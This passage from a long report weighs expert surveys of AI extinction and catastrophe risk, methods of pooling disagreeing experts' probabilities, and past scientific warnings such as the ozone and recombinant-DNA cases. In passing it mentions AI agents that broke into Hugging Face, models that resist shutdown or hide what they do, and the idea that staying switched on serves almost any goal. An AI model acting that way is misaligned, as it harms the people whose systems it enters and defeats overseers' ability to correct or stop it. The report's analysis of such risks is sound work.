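His broader complaint is harder to answer. When a survey question mentions extinction, respondents have to put a number on an idea they might never have raised themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a probability reveals little about the variety of their concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the UCL team valued its own question for its "insight into the current risk perceptions" of people close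 to the technology.

Grace replies to several critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025. She writes that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. She agrees that the numbers are not reliable forecasts. But like Price, she thinks governments have to act on rough guesses anyway, and she would rather have the guesses of many informed people than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

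Grace also considers whether people say "5 per cent" when they mean something far smaller. Some evidence for this comes from a separate study, which gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace points out that nobody else seems to have found this effect, and that a person who thinks the risk is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. She adds that many participants gave much higher answers, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. The whole result is therefore unlikely to be a mistake about decimals, but it is still unclear which format better reveals what people believe. A survey that gave both formats to AI researchers would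 be an inexpensive way to find out.

The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Grace concedes is a weakness. Some participants wrote in outcomes other than extinction. A headline saying that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction overstates the finding, because an unknown part of that 5 per cent is for futures in which people survive without power.

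### The dispute over who answered

Most of the researchers invited to take part in the two surveys did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually calm. This kind of selection can change the results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, though the question and the date also differed somewhat from the survey's.

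AI Impacts tried to keep worried people from being over-represented by describing the survey's subject only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants. Grace reports that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. In her worst case, the least worried 5 per cent quit early and another 5 per cent skipped the second question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a 5 per cent chance.

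That calculation covers people who started the survey but not the 85 per cent who never did. Grace's best evidence about them comes from comparing participants. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. That group is unlikely to include campaigners, so they probably did not produce the result. The same comparison also gives a reason to doubt the figure, since people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same number as everyone else. But people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection does not seem to remove the worry.

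Some people, including Dietterich, do decline surveys because of their opinions. AI Impacts asked people who declined its 2024 survey why, and two of the twelve who replied objected to the consequences they expected such research to have. Women took part about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These known biases are small and partly cancel out.

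Thirty-eight per cent of the 2,704 people who answered the general question, or about 1,030 published AI researchers, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, which is implausible, about 5 per cent of all those invited would still hold this view.

Grace criticises the UCL survey in turn and puts its response rate at 4 per cent, not 7.6. Both figures come from the same data. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6 per cent), 5,318 finished it (5.3 per cent) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3 per cent). Of those AI Impacts contacted, 15 per cent started its survey and 14 per cent finished, which is two to three times the UCL rates. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.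 It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered their figure of 3 per cent, but only an enormous bias could have reduced a majority to that level.

The bigger problem now is that the most quoted figures on what AI researchers believe date from 2023, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face or did much of the work in AI laboratories. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its list of blog posts indicates that it had still not posted results there as of January 2026.

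### Newer estimates, with other thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from a standing panel that began with more than 300 experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people, or over 800 million, die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

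| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. Experts who disagree about the danger may therefore be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time to prevent a catastrophe.

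These numbers are close to AI Impacts' 5 per cent, but they measure a different outcome. The institute's panel would count a pandemic that killed a billion people, even though that would not be extinction. Only AI Impacts would count a permanent takeover by machines that did not kill many people.

In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. This is the panel's best-known number, but it does not measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that progress will be slow, and expects nearly everyone to recognise it, should answer that question differently from one about how likely slow progress is. By the spring of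 2026 the experts predicted a greater impact from AI by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The same panel thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, while members of the public gave 35 per cent. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a machine to have aims of its own.

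A low threshold for "catastrophe" also explains much of the most alarming recent headline. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the university's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The experts answered, saw a summary of the group's answers and could then revise their own (the Delphi method). They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an event can pass this threshold without coming close to ending humanity.

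Even so, the Delphi experts seem gloomier than the institute's panel. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of turning catastrophic within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be only 10 per cent. The figure must lie between the two, since one cyberattack could belong to several categories. The institute's experts put a quarter of their 62 per cent before 2031, which implies a roughly 15 per cent chance of any event that meets even their lower limit of 50 deaths.

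The choice of experts probably accounts for part of the difference, because many on the Delphi panel specialise in AI risk, and people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously. MIT Sloan reports that the panel rated every risk under two scenarios, and that even assuming practical countermeasures, it gave several risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ratings that assume countermeasures are more useful to a government than the other set, because they indicate where the experts expect those measures to fall short.

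### What researchers want done

Agreement is easier to find when the question does not ask for a probability. For a survey published in 2025, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 answered. In the results, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement requires very little commitment. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent could agree, as could one who thought that a few colleagues should look into it.

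Field also found that only 21 per cent of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Not knowing these ideas may make people complacent, but people who think the subject is silly also have little reason to read about it. The survey had 111 participants, some of them safety researchers, so it is better evidence of how the two camps differ than of their relative size.

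Researchers who accept the concern do not necessarily want a slowdown. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster progress, even though roughly four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Giving AI safety research a higher priority had much broader support, at 70 per cent.

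Opinion on speed may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The comparison with the earlier result is loose, because a researcher could want faster progress in medical AI and slower progress at the frontier. "Slowing or stopping" also groups researchers who want a slower pace with those who want a ban. Field's question about when people should build AGI separates these positions. Its options, as listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), are never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. A majority for the first two combined might include very few people who support a permanent ban.

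Knowing how a model works does not make someone an expert on regulation. The American think tank CFR asked 350 foreign policy experts about 2035, and only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Those experts have no special insight into whether an AI would escape control, but their pessimism matters for any policy that relies on a regulator.

Worried experts are thus a small minority, about half of the field, or a clear majority, depending on the question asked. The Delphi study is not in the table because it reported the panel's estimates, not the share of experts who were worried.

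| Question asked | Fieldwork or publication | Share worried | Minority or majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existential risk your one greatest worry about AI? | 2024 | 3%, or at most 7% with alignment and control | Small minority |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 2024 | 9% | Small minority |
| Is a bad long-run outcome at least as likely as a good one? | 2023 | 32% | Minority |
| Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 2022 | 36% | Minority |
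| Is there at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction? | 2023 | 38% | Minority |
| Is there at least a 10% chance that loss of control leads to extinction or severe disempowerment? | 2023 | 51% | About half |
| If progress is rapid, is there at least a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100? | 2026 | At least 50% | Half or more |
| Is there at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction? | 2023 | 58% | Majority |
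| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 2025 | 78% | Large majority |
| Would slower AI progress make you most optimistic? | 2023 | 35% | Minority |
| Should frontier development slow down or stop? | 2026 | Over 50% | Majority |

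## When a minority of experts deserves a hearing

Worried experts could be right even on questions where they are a small minority. A voter or legislator who cannot follow the technical arguments has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), replied that it need not be. A patient who cannot read an X-ray may still have good reasons to think that one doctor reads them better than another. Goldman proposed comparing experts who disagree on five points: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

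### Who is an expert on a technology that does not exist

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions correctly. Nobody can yet show that they meet this standard for superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligent system. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Both sides of the AI dispute have many experts in that sense.

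The concern involves several questions that require different kinds of knowledge. Machine learning researchers know most about how training shapes a system's behaviour, and security engineers know most about whether a network can contain an agent trying to escape. Neither group learns from its work how quickly governments react to an accident. Hinton's and LeCun's opinions on what neural networks can learn therefore deserve more weight than their opinions on whether companies would stop in time.

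Who is in the minority also depends on which experts are counted. Many researchers in the AI field at large have hardly thought about loss of control, and many AI safety specialists chose their field because they were already worried, so neither group is a neutral judge of the risk.

### Arguments, credentials and track records

A layperson usually cannot judge the premises of a technical argument but can watch how experts debate it. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never replies, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows the subject better. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a witness can be coached to give them.

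By this test, the worried experts do well against LeCun. His complaint about badly designed sandboxes does not answer their point that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. They do less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objection that nobody has a sound basis for a probability of extinction still largely stands. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that some scientists dismiss the danger "without articulating much in the way of counterargument", which is fair to some critics but not to Narayanan and Kapoor.

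Credentials don't separate the camps, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award. The award shows that all three understand neural networks, but not that any of them can predict how neural networks will affect the world. Goldman also points out that degrees and accreditations partly measure agreement with the people who grant them. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

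Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns trust on the next one. Predictions of extinction can't be tested this way, since nobody would be left to check, but smaller predictions about what AI will do next year can be. This report discusses forecasters' records on those later.

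### Why head-counts mislead

Goldman's remaining tests, agreement and interests, need more care. A hundred experts who agree don't always count for more than ten. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no extra reason to believe him, even if there are thousands of them.

He shows this with probabilities. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Their opinions are evidence for H to the extent that they would be likelier to hold them if H were true than if it were false. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the strength of the two opinions together is

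P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

If Y copies X, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true. The second fraction is then 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence about H. The same holds if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

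Suppose each of ten experts is twice as likely to raise an alarm when a danger is real as when it isn't. A layperson puts the odds of a danger at 1 to 1,000, and then all ten experts raise the alarm. If they judged independently, their warnings multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the layperson should now think the danger is about as likely as not. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double, to 1 to 500.

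An expert who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none adds separate weight to the colleague's view, even though the two did not work in isolation. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent thinkers can outweigh a larger group of followers, so he would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about copied opinions does not hold in general, and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. One reason to give followers some weight is that choosing whom to follow can take judgement. If nine competent engineers separately decide to rely on the same colleague, their choices are some evidence that the colleague is reliable.

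Many experts on both sides of the AI dispute have probably copied their views from others. Many worried researchers learned the argument from the same few writers, and people may sign an open letter partly because of who else has signed it. A researcher who has never looked into the risk may likewise have picked up the view that it is science fiction from colleagues. The most informative experts are those who have visibly thought for themselves. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is evidently not repeating the companies' own account. He thinks the risk is rising quickly, but he also accuses AI companies of exaggerating how far the problem is purely one of coordination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

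### Who gains from alarm and who gains from denial

Money can change what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may be partly innocent, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify asking who funds an expert's work.

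Alarm makes AI companies' products sound powerful, and it may also lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. An outside audit that cost $10 million a year would barely affect a company with revenue of $10 billion, but it would use up all the revenue of a start-up that took in $10 million. A leading company might therefore welcome the audit even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

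There are several good replies. The concern is older than the companies, and Turing and Wiener had no chatbot to sell. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did in part of SB 53. If OpenAI wanted audits as a weapon against its rivals, it is also odd that it opposed them, as Alex Bores alleges. (It might still prefer a national rule that it had helped to write.)

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. It is an unusual thing to tell people who might buy shares, but companies also list dangers in documents for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits.

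Other companies and researchers benefit from denying the risk. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Jensen Huang has an obvious interest in telling AI companies to move as fast as they can. Meta would find it harder to catch up if an agreement locked in the current ranking of AI companies. LeCun promotes a rival design and would gain standing if language models turned out to be a dead end.

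Interests can distort research without anyone lying. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. An AI company or a campaign group could similarly choose a safety test that was bound to give the result it wanted.

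Researchers who resign are harder to accuse of greed because they usually give up a large salary, though they may gain an audience or a job with a rival. Their departure is good evidence that they mean what they say but much weaker evidence that they are right, since colleagues who aren't alarmed by the risk don't resign over it or write posts about it that reach millions of people.

Some critics still work in the laboratories. In one of a series of videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI-safety non-profit, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Employees in the series insisted that their fears were not marketing, and complained that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If they are right, ambitious employees have a reason to keep quiet. But Palisade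 has a cause to promote, so its videos are not a fair sample of employees.

People can be biased by an exaggerated belief in their own virtue as well as by money. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Goldman adds that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract funding. That could apply to safety organisations, whose donors give because they are afraid, and to critics who have built a following by playing down AI.

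Mixed motives do not disqualify anyone. Biddle and Leuschner draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that scientists' desire for fame or money can help a field because it spreads them over more lines of research. Harm becomes likely when people care only about the outcome they want and not about the truth, but this is very hard to prove. A layperson can more usefully discount an interested party's word and rely on evidence that does not require trust, such as the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is true whatever Altman's or Amodei's motives may be.

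Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to a proposed policy than to the warning behind it. Amodei could be right about the danger and still propose a rule that benefits Anthropic. Anyone who suspects this can compare what the rule would cost each company.

### Disagreement between equals

Goldman's tests do not strongly favour either camp. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends that philosophers stop looking for a solution of this kind. Experts have a related problem. LeCun knows that Hinton and Bengio have had access to much the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it, but disagree about how far peers should move towards each other's views.

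Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another calculates $45. If the two have been right equally often in past disagreements, each should become much less confident, and perhaps consider both answers about equally likely.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. Suppose two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that he was right in each disputed case, he would eventually be almost certain that he was the better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks each judge should give the other's opinion the same weight as his own.

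Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the peers started with. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent, and the facts they share support 20. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. Kelly thinks that the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less confident when a colleague rejects it, but should still count the proof as evidence. Kelly accepts, though, that the opinions of a great many peers who judge independently can outweigh everything else.

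On either view, an AI researcher who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should raise that estimate after learning that equally competent colleagues put it at 20 per cent, and they should lower theirs. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Hinton's independent assessment is that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. An independent assessment leaves out what colleagues think, so it is not yet the best estimate to act on.

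Elga's account of disagreement gives experts a reason to discount their opponents' views. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of the dying, so each has reason to think the other a poor judge of the subject. Likewise, LeCun believes that language models are a dead end, so he can distrust the judgement of anyone who fears them, and they can distrust his. A layperson with no informed opinion about language models has no such reason to ignore either side.

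### Combining 20 per cent with 0.1 per cent

Suppose that 10 per cent of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent, and the other 90 per cent put it at 0.1 per cent. A government that wants a single number could take the plain average:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

It could also average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.1 per cent means odds of 1 to 999. The average is then

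0.1 × ln(1/4) + 0.9 × ln(1/999) ≈ −6.35

which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 575, or 0.17 per cent. The plain average is 12 times higher. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 1 per cent would act on the plain average and do nothing on the other. The median, which surveys usually report, would be 0.1 per cent and would ignore the minority completely.

The plain average makes sense if one camp is right and nobody can tell which. If the worried camp puts the risk at 20 per cent and has a 10 per cent chance of being right, its view alone adds 2 percentage points to the average. But a few people with extreme views can have a lot of influence. If one expert in a hundred were certain of doom, that expert would add a full percentage point whatever the others believed.

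Averaging the log odds gives extreme optimists more influence, and extreme pessimists less, than a plain average does. It also gives the same result whether the government averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose everyone learns something that is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and so multiplies their odds by ten. The log method gives 1.7 per cent in either order. The plain average gives 17.6 per cent if the government averages before the news and 8.0 per cent if it averages afterwards. The two plain-average results agree only if the government also gives the worried camp more weight because the news surprised them less.

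The log method's weakness is that it depends heavily on tiny numbers.

| What the 90 per cent say | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2.0% | 0.00035% |

If the majority says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average taken on a log scale falls by a factor of 500. A single expert who says zero would bring it to zero. This is a serious problem for estimating AI risk, because we can learn little from forecasters' records about how well they judge very small probabilities.

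Neither method is right if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors each start with a 1 per cent chance that a patient has a certain disease. Each finds a different, unrelated symptom and raises the estimate to 20 per cent. Together, the symptoms justify an estimate of about 86 per cent, while any average of the two doctors' estimates would be 20 per cent.

AI experts mostly have the same evidence but disagree about what it means, and about the basic question of whether people could control a superintelligence at all. The plain average therefore fits this dispute better, but each camp's weight should reflect how likely it is to be right, and the number of experts in it is a poor guide to that. A layperson who gave the worried camp only a 5 per cent chance of being right would arrive at an overall estimate of 1.1 per cent.

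### When dissent does harm

Giving a minority a hearing can sometimes slow the growth of knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner describe how two critics published a flawed attack on a graph of past temperatures by the climate scientist Michael Mann and his colleagues. A congressman later sent Mann a long list of demands for information about his funding, data and research, and answering them took time away from his work.

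They argue that dissent from a hypothesis holds back knowledge if all of the following are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from mistakes at the public's expense.
4. Mistakes in one direction mostly hurt producers, and mistakes in the other mostly hurt the public.

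This list is based on an argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Scientists can never prove a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug has no serious side effects needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Worried AI experts dissent from the claim that development is safe enough to continue. They do not fit Biddle and Leuschner's description of harmful dissent, because they want to protect the public at the producers' expense. Sceptics who reject the claim that AI could end humanity come closer to fitting it, since a mistake would be disastrous and developers benefit from fewer restrictions. But extinction would kill the developers too, so the public would not bear the risk alone. It is also hard to accuse anyone of violating the field's standards,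 because it has no established one for estimating the chance of an AI takeover, whereas toxicologists had one for choosing rats. Biddle and Leuschner do not claim that their criteria cover every harmful case, so failing to meet them does not fully clear either side.

Other philosophers use different criteria for unacceptable dissent. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that the essential ingredients of such dissent are skewed research and effective publicity, and that an outside agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, looks partly at whether dissenters demand an amount of evidence outside the accepted range. AI researchers have not agreed on such a range.

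Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* that it is "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. They add in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed, and that the usual responses to it could make matters worse. In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* (2018), they propose instead to give the public good reasons to trust scientists. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, replies that someone still has to expose dissent that an interested party has manufactured.

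There is no settled consensus in AI to protect, so discouraging either camp would be hard to justify. Requiring experts to disclose who pays them is a much milder step that leaves everyone free to speak.

### Being heard, being investigated and being obeyed

An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe deserves a reply from the authority that runs it. If the engineer points to a crack, the authority should send an inspector. The authority should still decide whether to close the bridge in the meantime, because it also has to consider the ambulances that use it.

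Experts in a minority deserve a hearing if they have relevant knowledge, make an argument that others can examine and are willing to answer objections. These requirements are modest, and worried AI experts and their main critics all meet them, however many are on each side.

A warning needs a stronger case to be investigated than to be heard, because research takes money and there are always more alarms than anyone can check. The case is stronger if several experts reached the same worry independently, if a mistake would do great harm and if research could settle at least part of the question. The warning about losing control of AI meets all three conditions, although nobody knows exactly how independent the experts are. Researchers can test whether models resist being shut down or hide what they are doing. Even a 0.17 per cent chance of catastrophe is high enough to justify such tests. Sceptics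 can support them too, as Brookings did when it backed alignment research.

Expertise does not give anyone a right to be obeyed. A ban or a slowdown would restrict other people, and whether it would work depends on diplomacy, law and economics, about which AI researchers have no special knowledge. Even a majority of experts has no such right. If 90 per cent of AI researchers considered the danger negligible, others would have good reason to worry less, but the researchers would not be entitled to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

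## How earlier warnings by scientific minorities turned out

Scientists have often raised alarms that most of their colleagues doubted or had never considered. Four well-known cases from 1968 to 2020 ended very differently from one another. Some of the people who raised these alarms led their fields and were in a minority only because few others had looked at the question.

### Ozone: a sound warning and an effective remedy

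Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they were not poisonous, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleague Mario Molina calculated that released CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each atom could destroy up to 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. They published the hypothesis in June 1974, and in September Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years.

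Neither man had a background in atmospheric chemistry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone, so the manufacturers had some reason to call the theory "purely speculative". In a 1975 advertisement quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, asked for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Rowland campaigned openly for a ban, and professional bodies sometimes invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation.

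The United States acted before anyone had proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. Several companies switched to other propellants, and in 1978 regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Sprays had used more than half of American CFC production, and the alternatives were cheaper. Most of Europe continued to use CFC sprays.

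Estimates of the danger then went up and down. The table gives the eventual ozone loss that panels of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted, as reported in Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) and NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

| Year of estimate | Predicted eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

A legislator who followed these numbers would have felt reassured by 1984. That October, British scientists detected a 40 per cent loss of ozone over Antarctica. The models had not predicted it because they left out reactions on icy cloud particles, which make the destruction far worse over the continent. Rowland and Molina had identified the right chemicals and mechanism, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the damage.

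In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed only to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Early in 1988, DuPont's president still told the US Senate that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to BBVA OpenMind. In March, NASA reported that ozone over the United States had fallen by up to 6.2 per cent in winter, and DuPont promised to phase out CFC production.

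Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly, and by 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Chemical substitutes made this easier. In 1987 experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, but CFCs sold for less than $2 a kilogram. A technology without a close substitute would be much harder to give up.

Scientists expected in 2022 that, under current policies, the ozone layer would recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak. Factories are still allowed to use these chemicals as raw materials,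 however, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that the resulting emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

### Recombinant DNA: a smaller danger than feared and a cheap remedy

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

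In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The scientists acknowledged that the danger was only potential, but nobody could show that the experiments were safe.

Researchers generally observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Experiments that seemed harmless could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench. Riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the participants agreed to postpone the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned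 the rules into guidelines for the research it funded.

Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into gut bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. This is better evidence about the risk than the absence of an epidemic, because the precautions might have prevented one. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

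The Asilomar rules delayed some research, including work on cancer viruses, but did little lasting harm. They were easy to relax because they were guidelines, which an agency could revise without a new law. They were also easy to enforce, since relatively few laboratories could do the work and many depended on public grants. Frontier AI companies have private money and commercial rivals, so a voluntary pause would be much harder to keep. Asilomar also dealt only with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Rules designed to prevent accidents may do nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

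### Population: a wrong forecast and a harmful remedy

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He had some grounds for worry. The world's population of 3.5 billion was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after its monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966.

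But plant breeders already had high-yielding wheat, and India had a record harvest the year the book came out. Its wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people during the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had forecast. The world now has more than 8 billion people, and birth rates have fallen sharply.

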